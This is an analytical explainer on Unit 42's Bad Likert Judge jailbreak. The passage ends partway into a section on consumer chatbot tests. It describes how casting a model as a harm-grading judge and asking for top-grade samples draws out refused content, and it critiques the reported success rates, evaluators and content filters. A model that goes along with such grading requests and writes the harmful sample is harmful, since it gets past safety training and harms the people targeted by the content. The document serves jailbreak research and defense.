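# Unit 42's Bad Likert Judge Jailbreak Technique

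## What Bad Likert Judge is and why it was expected to work

Bad Likert Judge is a technique for getting a large language model to write material that its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker asks the model to act as a judge who grades how harmful texts are, and then asks it for a sample text at each grade. The sample for the top grade may be text the model would have refused to write if asked directly. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, introduced the technique in its article *Bad Likert Judge*. Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* dates the article to December 30, 2024, and PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* dates it to December 31. The Hacker News' *AI Jailbreak* (2025) credits the article to Yongzhe Huang, Yang Ji, Wenjun Hu, Jay Chen, Akshata Rao and Danny Tsechansky.

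### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model learns from a very large amount of text, some of it about malware, weapons or hatred. Developers therefore add safety training, which makes the model itself refuse harmful requests. Unit 42 calls the result "internal guardrails". A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

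Many services add a second layer, a content filter, which is a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the response or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Unit 42 recommends filters as a defense against Bad Likert Judge, but the technique targets only the safety training.

A jailbreak can be single-turn, using one message, or multi-turn, using several messages in one conversation. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the model's later replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation. Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, an article on another of the group's techniques, argues that safety measures typically focus more on individual prompts than on the surrounding conversation. Bad Likert Judge is a short multi-turn technique that uses two messages, and sometimes one or two more.

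Researchers call the model under attack the target model. A second model, the evaluator, often decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, and the baseline is the same rate for harmful requests sent directly to the target model. Differences between these rates are measured in percentage points, so an increase from 20% to 50% is 30 points, though it is a relative increase of 150%. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* reports an average attack success rate of about 71.6% for Bad Likert Judge across six models.

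### How the technique works

The name comes from the Likert scale, a rating scale used in survey research that the American social psychologist Rensis Likert invented. On a typical questionnaire, 1 means that the respondent strongly disagrees with a statement and 5 means that they strongly agree. Unit 42's scale rates harmfulness instead of agreement, which is why SC Media calls it "Likert-like". Any graded rubric would serve the same purpose.

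The attacker first asks the target model to judge how harmful other models' answers are, and gives it guidelines for each grade. Techopedia points out that there are no other models, so the role is a pretext. The attacker then asks for a sample answer at each grade. The sample for the lowest grade can be innocuous, but the one for the highest has to contain the harmful content itself, or something close to it, and the attacker keeps that one. Unit 42 found that when the first result lacked detail, asking the model to elaborate once or twice often produced more.

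A harmless example can have the same structure. Suppose a streaming service tells its chat assistant never to reveal the ending of a certain murder mystery. When a viewer asks who the killer is, the assistant declines. The viewer then asks for help grading audience reviews by how much they give away. A grade 1 review mentions only the cast and the mood, a grade 2 review hints at a twist, and a grade 3 review names the killer. The assistant agrees, which seems sensible because grading reviews could help keep spoilers off the page. The viewer then asks for a sample review at each grade. An accurate grade 3 sample names the killer, even though the viewer's last request didn't mention the ending.

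The analogy is loose in one respect, because the assistant's rule comes from an instruction, while a real model's refusals come from training. But it does illustrate one way the trick could fail. The assistant could go along with the request without revealing the real killer, either by inventing one or by describing what a grade 3 review would contain without writing it.

### Neighboring techniques

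Discussions of Bad Likert Judge often mention three earlier jailbreaks. Crescendo, which Russinovich and two Microsoft colleagues published in April 2024, starts with an innocuous question and escalates gradually, each step building on the model's last reply. Deceptive Delight, also from Unit 42, places an unsafe topic among benign ones so that the model focuses on the harmless parts. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes filling a single prompt with many invented dialogues (up to 256 in the company's tests) in which an assistant answers harmful questions.

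Some press coverage confused many-shot attacks with multi-turn ones. The Hacker News called Bad Likert Judge a "multi-turn (aka many-shot)" attack and listed Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as examples of many-shot attacks, though neither is one. A "shot" is an example inside the prompt, and a "turn" is an exchange with the model, so a many-shot attack can fit in one message and a multi-turn attack doesn't need to include any examples. Unit 42 may have added to the confusion by writing that many-shot jailbreaking sends the model "many rounds of prompts" before the harmful question, which sounds like a conversation. It also described multi-turn attacks as running across multiple conversations when it meant multiple messages.

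### Unit 42's explanation

Unit 42 gives its reasons for expecting the technique to work in a few sentences. Set out as an argument, with a middle step that the article leaves implicit, they come to this:

1. A model that can grade harm has learned what harmful content is.
2. A model refuses when it recognizes a request as harmful.
3. A request to illustrate a grade may not register as a harmful request, so the model may answer it.

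The "may" is Unit 42's own hedge. The article reports how often the technique succeeded but includes no measurements of what happened inside the models, so evidence for the individual steps has to come from other sources.

There is good evidence that models have learned what harm is. Unit 42's Deceptive Delight article cites the benchmark JailbreakBench, whose model-based judge agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time. More evidence comes from models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers they compute for each token, or fragment of text. Researchers can average these over many harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and treat the result as a "direction" that stands for harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, extracts such a direction and shows that it affects the model's answers.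 The researchers asked models whether a given harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the representation along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along a different direction, one that produces refusals, generally left the answer at no.

A model may be able to recognize harmful content without being able to produce it. Someone who has never seen a film can tell that a review naming the killer is a spoiler, but couldn't have written that spoiler. A model might grade a text about malware correctly, yet produce only generalities when asked to write one. In Techopedia's small trial of the technique, the responses were mostly general descriptions, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to go further and write malicious code. That refusal may reflect safety training more than a lack of knowledge, so it is unclear from the trial which of the two limited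 the answers.

The link between recognizing harm and refusing is the weakest part of the argument. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without changing the model's internal judgment of harm. According to an accompanying forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a model may also refuse an instruction that it internally judges harmless.

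In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three jailbreaks on this basis, chiefly in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a rule-free persona left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed refusal. Prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Prompts from an automated rewording method suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal, and still succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal alone determines whether a model refuses. The team then fine-tuned models so that the two signals rise together on harmful inputs. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. This suggests that the gap between recognizing harm and refusing is a real weakness, although the fine-tuning also included plain examples of refusals, which may account for some of the drop.

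Recognition matters to some extent. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the internal harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most, which used distracting material and poems, did not have the highest attack success rates.

Unit 42's explanation of Bad Likert Judge does not address the possibility that the target model might recognize the top-grade sample as harmful and write it anyway, because it has accepted the role of a judge and supplying examples is part of that role. Casting a model as a judge is a mild form of roleplay, and *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work showing that models in roleplay settings can comply even when their reasoning acknowledges the risk.

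The closest evidence on whether an indirect request looks harmless to the model comes from a July 2025 Microsoft study of Crescendo, a different jailbreak from Bad Likert Judge. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) covers Llama-3-8B and a version of it hardened against single-turn jailbreaks. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell the models' representations of harmful exchanges from those of benign ones, and the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on unseen single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful response from a successful Crescendo conversation and fed it back to the model with varying amounts of the preceding conversation.

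The response was identical each time, but the classifiers marked fewer of its tokens as harmful as more of the conversation came before it. They marked more again when a blunt request for the same content replaced the conversation. So context can change how a model represents identical words, which is roughly what Unit 42's argument requires. The number of separate messages seems to matter less, since pasting the whole conversation into a single prompt gave nearly identical results. Unit 42's explanation does not depend on the number of messages either, because it attributes the jailbreak's success to the indirect wording.

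These findings carry over only in part. The detailed analysis covered five conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. More importantly, they think Crescendo works because no single prompt contains anything openly harmful, whereas the grading guidelines in Bad Likert Judge name the harmful subject in the first message. If the model fails to recognize that request as harmful, it would have to be because the request looks like safety work, where harmful topics and requests for examples are normal. That seems plausible, but the Crescendo results do not test it.

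Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing the harmful response, even when it had been missing while the model read the prompt. They argue that the model had already committed to answering by then. If Bad Likert Judge works the same way, it could succeed even if the signal were missing only while the model read the prompt. This finding fits poorly with the Crescendo study, where the response itself looked benign, but the two teams used different attacks and measurement methods, and neither tested Bad Likert Judge.

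### Why models keep the ability to grade

A developer could not sensibly respond by training a model to lose its ability to grade harm, because too much else relies on that ability, including research on jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators, including JailbreakBench's, which prompts a general-purpose model to give a verdict under a fixed rubric. Unit 42 also had a second model grade the responses in its experiment on a three-grade scale of harmfulness, and remarks that this resembles how the attack works.

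Filtering draws on the same ability. The "Latent Guard" in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses a model's internal harmfulness signal to detect unsafe prompts. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated filter model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable models that classify messages against a developer's written policy, which is the kind of job that the first message of Bad Likert Judge pretends to offer.

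## The experiment on six models

Unit 42 tested Bad Likert Judge on six language models that it describes as state-of-the-art. It numbered the models instead of naming them, to avoid giving a false impression of any provider. It ran the main test without content filters and a separate test with them.

The requests fell into eight categories, which the team based on the published policies of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven cover harmful content: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities and malware. The eighth is system prompt leakage, in which the attacker tries to make the model reveal the confidential instructions that define its role in a product.

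The team drew up a list of topics for each category, which produced 1,440 cases, and used the same requests for the baseline and for Bad Likert Judge. Unit 42 does not break the cases down by model or category. If 1,440 is the total for all six models, an even spread would put 30 cases in each category for each model. If every model received all 1,440, each category would have 180 cases per model. A measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way with 30 cases, and about 6 with 180. Small differences between categories in one model could therefore be due to chance.

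### Results by model and category

Direct requests rarely succeeded against five of the six models. The baseline success rate was 0% in every category for Model 1 and in most categories for Models 2 to 5. Under Bad Likert Judge, Model 1's rates for the seven kinds of harmful content ranged from 67% for weapons to 88% for sexual content, and Model 2's ranged from 75% to 88%. The highest rate for Models 3 and 4 was 90%, which Model 3 reached for hate and malware and Model 4 for sexual content and harassment.

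Model 6 was much weaker to begin with, and direct requests succeeded 59.4% of the time. Bad Likert Judge raised that to 87.6%, the highest rate of any model, though the increase was the smallest.

The technique succeeded least often against Model 5, averaging 36.9%, according to SC Media. Its success rate was 93% for hate and over 75% for harassment, but only 11% for illegal activities. The average for the other four kinds of harmful content must therefore be roughly 20% or less. The developer may have trained the model more thoroughly in the areas with low rates, or the model may have had less to reveal there, but the published results don't show which.

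Harassment was the weakest category at baseline. Direct requests succeeded 20% of the time in Models 3 and 4, 40% in Model 5 and 60% in Model 6. Unit 42 infers that safety training protects less well against harassment, but a high baseline can also mean that the requests were mild. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts behind an earlier large comparison of jailbreaks, where baselines ranged from 31% to 52%. Many of the supposedly harmful prompts did not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In Unit 42's test, the same harassment requests had a baseline of 0% in Models 1 and 2, which somewhat supports the idea that the other models had weaker training, but this is hard to confirm without the requests themselves.

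Unit 42 says its earlier test of Deceptive Delight confirms the weakness on harassment. But the text of the Deceptive Delight article says violence had the highest success rates in most models, and it does not single out harassment. It also reports consistently low rates for hate, a category where Bad Likert Judge had some of its highest rates. The ranking of categories seems to depend a good deal on the technique and the topics chosen.

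System prompt leakage followed a different pattern from the other categories. The rate rose from 0% to 100% in Model 1 and stayed at 0% in the other five, whose answers Unit 42 describes as too generic to be harmful. The article does not explain how the team checked that Model 1's answers reproduced a real system prompt. A model can invent a plausible prompt, and an evaluator that doesn't know the real one would have trouble telling them apart.

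### Reconciling the published averages

Unit 42's article puts the average gain at "more than 60%" in its summary and at over 75 percentage points in its results section. Its average rates for individual models under attack also conflict. The captions give 81, 72, 73, 74, 32 and 77% for Models 1 to 6, while the chart comparing all six gives 77.7% for Model 1, 36.9% for Model 5 and 87.6% for Model 6.

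Unit 42 does not explain the differences, but the two sets of averages agree if those in the captions include system prompt leakage and those in the comparison chart leave it out. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers.

1. The captions include leakage. In Model 2, leakage has a rate of 0% and the next-lowest category has 75%. Seven rates of 75% or more cannot average 72%, so the caption must also count the zero.
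2. The chart appears to exclude it. For Model 6, adding a leakage rate of 0% to the chart's average gives 87.6 × 7/8 ≈ 77, as in the caption. For Model 5, 36.9 × 7/8 ≈ 32, which also matches. For Model 1, where leakage always succeeded, (7 × 77.7 + 100) / 8 ≈ 80.5, which agrees with the caption's 81 within rounding.
3. For Models 2 to 4, where leakage stayed at 0%, multiplying the captions' averages by 8/7 gives the missing values for the chart.
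4. The captions also list the few baselines above 0% in Models 2 to 5. Dividing their sum by seven gives each model's average baseline without leakage.

| Model | Under attack, all eight categories | Under attack, without leakage | Baseline, without leakage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 77.7% (chart) | 0% | 77.7 |
| 2 | 72% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 81.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 79.7 |
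| 4 | 74% | 84.6% | 2.9% | 81.7 |
| 5 | 32% | 36.9% (chart) | 5.7% | 31.2 |
| 6 | 77% | 87.6% (chart) | 59.4% (chart) | 28.2 |
| Mean | 68.2% | 75.4% | 12.1% | 63.3 |

The mean attack success rate, weighting each model equally, rises from 12.1% to 75.4%. This gain of about 63 points fits "more than 60%" if that means percentage points, since the relative increase is more than 500%. The "over 75 percentage points" in the results section looks like the success rate under attack, mislabeled as the gain.

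The reconstruction also agrees with other details in the article. A description of a later chart, which repeats the unfiltered rates, puts Models 2 to 4 above Model 1's 77.7%. Unit 42 reports that Model 4 had the largest gain, at more than 80 points, and Model 6 the smallest. The table matches both claims, although Model 4's lead over Model 2 is within rounding error. If the averages included leakage, Model 1 would have the largest gain and Model 4's would be 71.5 points.

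If the models count equally, the average gain can't be over 75 points. Model 6 gained 28.2 points, Model 5 could have gained at most 36.9, and Model 1 at most 77.7, so the other three would have to average more than 102.

SC Media's mean success rate of 71.6% matches neither 75.4% nor the 68.2% that includes leakage. It is also too low to fit the chart, because if Models 2 to 4 all exceed 77.7%, the mean of the six models must be above 72.5%. SC Media does not show its calculation, but averaging over individual cases could give a different result if some categories had more cases than others. Techopedia gave 75% as the gain in one place and as the success rate in another.

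### The evaluator

Unit 42's evaluator graded each response on a three-point scale, separate from the scale used in the attack. A response scored 1 if the model refused or wrote nothing harmful, 2 if the answer was relevant to the harmful topic but too vague to be harmful, and 3 if it contained very specific information or detailed steps. The article does not state the cutoff for success, but the definition of a 2 implies that only a 3 counts.

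The researchers checked the evaluator against responses scored by hand. It agreed with the human scores 85% of the time (its accuracy). Its precision, the share of judged successes that were real, was also 85%. Its recall, the share of real successes it caught, was 83%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84.

A precision of 0.85 means that of every 100 attacks the evaluator judges successful, about 85 are real successes and 15 are false alarms. The evaluator also misses some real successes. If those 85 are 83% of all real successes, the true total is about 102, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out on Unit 42's benchmark.

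The evaluator's misses and false flags may not cancel out in the experiment, because precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful. The four scores imply that just under half of the benchmark responses were harmful, and that the evaluator wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. If only 10 of a model's 100 responses were harmful, the evaluator would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 90, so most of the successes it counted would be false. If 75 were harmful, it would correctly flag about 62 and wrongly flag about 3, so 95% of the successes it counted would be real.

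This calculation assumes that the evaluator makes errors at the same rate everywhere, and Unit 42's results suggest that it doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A recall of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.13 should keep the measured rate between about 13% and 83%, whatever the model does. Yet Model 1 had a baseline of 0%, and Model 6 reached 87.6% under attack. The zeros probably occur because plain refusals are easy to recognize. False alarms would then come mostly from answers that discuss a harmful subject but give little harmful detail, and Bad Likert Judge probably produces more of those than direct requests do. If so, the errors inflate the rate under attack more than the baseline and exaggerate the gain.

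Studies from 2026 found larger problems with other evaluators. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for more than 6,000 responses from four open models for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four published evaluators did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the evaluator's precision. The test was unusually hard, though, because the human labelers saw only responses that another evaluator had marked as harmful, which excluded most of the easy refusals.

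*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four evaluators with human labels on 596 responses from an existing benchmark. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The other three were small general-purpose models prompted to grade, the type of evaluator Unit 42 used. Their precision was 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall was only 0.06 to 0.65, so they would greatly understate an attack's success. Gao recommends multiplying reported rates by precision, which would lower Unit 42's average from 75.4% to about 64%. But this correction is meant for evaluators that flag too much, and it ignores missed successes. It would probably lower the rate too much for an evaluator like Unit 42's, which had about as many false negatives as false positives on the benchmark.

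The choice of evaluator can change the result even when the responses stay the same. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Garak, an open-source tool that checks models for vulnerabilities. In 22 of 25 attack categories, Garak's default evaluator and a language model disagreed on more than 5% of the responses, and reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction. Most of Garak's evaluators use simple rules such as keyword matching, so two capable language models would probably disagree less.

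Evaluator error is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if only half of the successes the evaluator counted for Model 1 were real, its attack success rate would have risen from 0% to about 39%. The exact averages, and the ranking of models with similar scores, are much less certain.

### Other explanations for the gain

The baseline uses a single message, while Bad Likert Judge uses several and asks for detail. Unit 42 does not report how many cases needed follow-ups. The evaluator gives its top score only to specific information, so a request for more detail could turn a 2 into a 3 without making the model more likely to answer. A baseline of 0% also does not prove that a model refused every direct request, since some replies may have been brief answers that scored 2.

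In Unit 42's test of Deceptive Delight, a third message, asking the model to expand on the unsafe topic, raised the average harmfulness score by 21% and the score for relevance and detail by 33%. A fourth message brought no significant increase.

Extra attempts can also raise a success rate by chance. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 answers was. The success rate was 83%, compared with a single-try baseline of 31% that an earlier study had reported for the same model. Bad Likert Judge involves only a few messages, so chance can raise its success rate less. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 5% chance per try becomes 19% over four tries, far below the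 success rates for Models 1 to 4.

Asking again might account for Model 6's entire rise to 87.6%. If each try independently succeeded 59.4% of the time, two tries would succeed 84% of the time and three tries 93%. The real effect of asking again would probably be smaller, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that limits on turns and retries, along with the choice of evaluator, had a large effect on the measured success of multi-turn jailbreaks.

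The experiment also has no control that isolates the rating scale, so the technique may work just as well without the scale. The gain might come from the role of judge, from asking for examples instead of instructions, from the demand for detail, or from the conversation before the harmful answer. Sending the direct request with the same follow-ups would have shown how much the extra messages contribute. Keeping the two steps but removing the scale would have shown whether the scale matters.

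The results for Bad Likert Judge are hard to compare with those for Deceptive Delight. Deceptive Delight had an average success rate of 64.6%, against a baseline of 5.8%, but Unit 42 tested it on eight models with different requests and a different scoring rule. Unit 42 also repeated each Deceptive Delight case five times to make the averages more reliable, and reports no such repetition for Bad Likert Judge.

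Outside researchers can't add the missing controls to the original experiment because Unit 42 didn't name the models or the evaluator, or publish the full set of requests and responses. Anyone who repeats the test has to choose new models, write new requests and use another evaluator, and any of those changes could change the success rate.

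## The test of content filters and the cost of filtering

Unit 42 also ran Bad Likert Judge against the six models with content filters on. A prompt filter classifies the user's message before it reaches the model, and a response filter classifies the model's response before the user sees it. Some filters cover a single subject, such as violence, while others detect attempts to manipulate the model.

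Bad Likert Judge is hard for a prompt filter to detect, much as it is for the model, because the request resembles ordinary safety work. A filter strict enough to block every request to grade harmful text would also block requests from content moderators and researchers. The attack is easier to detect in the response, where the harmful sample appears in plain text and a filter can classify it regardless of how the user asked for it. In the murder mystery example, a filter that checks outgoing messages for the killer's name would stop the grade 3 review whether the viewer asked for the name outright or for a sample review.

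The drawback of filtering is delay. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that a response filter may have to wait for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the wait with a classifier that updates its score after every token and can stop a response midway.

### The 89.2-point figure

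For the second run, Unit 42 turned on every prompt and response filter available and chose the strictest setting. It reports that the filters lowered the attack success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. This can't be right, because the highest average for any model before filtering was 87.6%. Even if the filters had blocked every attack, the mean for the six models would have fallen by only about 75 points.

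The 89.2% figure makes sense as a relative reduction. Reducing a mean success rate of 75.4% by 89.2% leaves 75.4 × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 8.1%, a drop of about 67 percentage points. Starting from SC Media's lower average of 71.6% gives 7.7%, so roughly 8% of attempts still succeeded in either case.

SC Media printed the reduction as "89.2%", which fits this reading, but did not comment on the difference. Unit 42 gave the figure in percentage points twice in the original article and again in February 2025, in *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, where it used the figure to support a recommendation to use the strictest filter settings.

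The true rate of harmful answers with filters on could be well below the measured 8%. If the evaluator's precision in the experiment was between 85% and 95%, the range worked out earlier, then 4 to 11 percentage points of the 75% attack success rate without filters were false alarms. A good filter would let those harmless responses through, and the evaluator would still count them as successful attacks.

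The test leaves out three things that a company choosing a filter would need to know. Unit 42 does not report results for prompt and response filters separately, so the test can't confirm that response filters are what stops the technique. Prompt filters may have blocked many attempts at the first message of Bad Likert Judge, which names the harmful subject. The test also included no ordinary requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. Unit 42 reports no attempt to adapt the attack to the filters, although it acknowledges that determined attackers could get around them.

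### Three platforms compared

Unit 42 did measure false alarms in a later study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which compares the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025. It put the same model behind each platform's filters and again chose the strictest settings.

The 1,000 benign prompts included general knowledge questions, mathematics problems, image descriptions and requests to review code. Some contained words such as "kill" or "drugs" in a harmless sense. The 123 malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, and human reviewers had judged each of them a successful jailbreak in earlier tests.

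| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by prompt filter | Benign prompts blocked by prompt filter | Harmful responses blocked by response filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 8 of 14 |

The figure for Platform 1 is uncertain. If its prompt filter blocked 65 malicious prompts, it missed 58, but the article's breakdown of the misses lists only 51.

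Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 and 125 more harmless ones. The extra false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because most real users are not attackers. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were malicious, Platform 2 would block about 91 of those and about 600 harmless prompts. Platform 3 would block one or two more of the malicious prompts, but about 13,000 harmless ones. The actual number of false alarms would depend on what people ask, since 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms in the test were mathematics questions. All seven false alarms on Platforms 1 and 2 were requests to review code.

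To test the response filters, the team turned off the prompt filters. The model's own safety training stopped 109 of the 123 malicious prompts, which left 14 harmful responses for each platform's filter to catch. The three filters missed five, one and six of them, respectively. In a separate count in the article, the response filters blocked only two, one and zero responses, apparently because that count covers only prompts that had already passed the prompt filter.

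Prompt filters did at least as well as response filters in this study. With only the prompt filters on, the model gave harmful answers to five prompts on Platform 1 and none on the other two. This is somewhat surprising because a response filter can examine the harmful text itself, but 14 responses are too few to show which kind of filter works better.

All 123 malicious prompts were single-turn, so the study does not retest Bad Likert Judge. The model's safety training also stopped 89% of these prompts, whereas safety training had stopped only about a quarter of Bad Likert Judge attempts. Filters would therefore have far more harmful text to catch against Bad Likert Judge.

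### Filters against multi-turn attacks

Academic tests of other multi-turn jailbreaks have produced conflicting results about how well filters work. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten jailbreaks past six filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak. Crescendo, the only multi-turn attack among them, succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4o without a filter. The filter model Llama Guard missed 4% of the Crescendo attempts when it checked both prompts and responses. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 1%.

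Most of those detections came from the prompts. Llama Guard flagged the prompts in 95% of Crescendo attempts but the responses in only 11%. Since 43% of the attempts produced a harmful response, it caught at most about a quarter of the harmful responses. The o3 model flagged 39% of the responses, which could include nearly all of the harmful ones. The advantage of checking responses therefore depends on how well the filter recognizes harmful text.

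Wang and colleagues had much worse results against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack that revises its approach as it goes. It succeeded against Llama-3-8B 91% of the time without a filter and 95% or 96% of the time with each of three response filters, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test of 100 prompts. The best defense in the comparison lowered the rate only to 64%. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) still describes multi-turn jailbreaks as an important limitation of current filters.

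The difference probably has a lot to do with whether attacks are adapted to the filters. Xin and colleagues note that most of the jailbreaks they tested were not designed to get past filters, and neither was Bad Likert Judge, as Unit 42 describes it. Its 8% figure is therefore better evidence about attackers who use the published technique unchanged than about those who keep adjusting it.

Published false-alarm rates vary even more than detection rates. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same topic, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% of the benign prompts, o3 flagged 14%, and PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, flagged all of them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% for PromptGuard on a different set of benign prompts. The versions of the filter may differ, but the choice of prompts probably matters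 too, because a harmless question about bombs is much easier to misclassify than one about cooking.

Filters also vary widely in the time and money they take to run. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per Crescendo sample, while o3 took about 7 seconds and cost roughly one cent. A cent is little for a single conversation but would add up for a service with millions of users, and a chat user would certainly notice a seven-second delay.

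### Trained classifiers since 2025

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on filters that a developer trains for a particular danger. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. The classifiers in the main tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results therefore overlap with only a small part of what Unit 42 tested, and they provide little evidence of how well filters handle hate or harassment.

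Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in enough detail. Unlike Unit 42, the team also measured how much each of the two kinds of filter contributed. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks on the safety-trained model succeeded about 14% of the time. A prompt classifier lowered that to 2%, and adding a response classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

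The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version kept most of the protection while refusing far less traffic. It reduced the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

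*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, in which the classifier reads each response together with the conversation, because some answers look harmless until one reads the request that produced them. To save computing, a simple probe first screens every exchange using the model's internal representations and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

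Testers made about 198,000 attempts against this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the rate measured for the older design, they would have found about four. The new system is probably stronger, but with so few vulnerabilities to compare, some of the improvement could be luck.

These results may not apply to Bad Likert Judge because the preceding conversation could cause the probe to classify harmful text as benign, as happened with the classifiers in the Microsoft study of Crescendo. The larger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets through. Anthropic's training data includes multi-turn attacks, which may prevent this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report results for Bad Likert Judge.

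Even so, the results show that a classifier trained for a narrow subject can now filter effectively with little overhead. The evidence for general-purpose filters is much more mixed. Attackers can also find ways around filters, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

A filter with a low average rate of false alarms can still block many harmless requests in one field. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately blocked many requests it considered probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones, which the company calls a safety margin. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding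 and debugging. The cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block all malware development, one of Unit 42's categories. Anthropic says they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests that lean towards defense, such as looking for software flaws that other models can already find.

Biology users lost more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The service sent those queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so a false alarm did less harm to the user. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still do not, so professional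 biologists can't yet use it for research or drug development.

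## Later tests on other systems, and the reception

Academic researchers do not appear to have repeated the six-model experiment. Unit 42 also ran the largest other test of Bad Likert Judge, and the few remaining tests are small or informal.

### Seventeen consumer products

For its February 2025 article on web products, Unit 42 tried eight jailbreak strategies on 17 consumer chatbots and text generators. The team picked popular products from a list by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tested each with its default model, and did not name them. The results date from November 10, 2024, seven weeks before the Bad Likert Judge article came out, so developers could not yet have responded to it.

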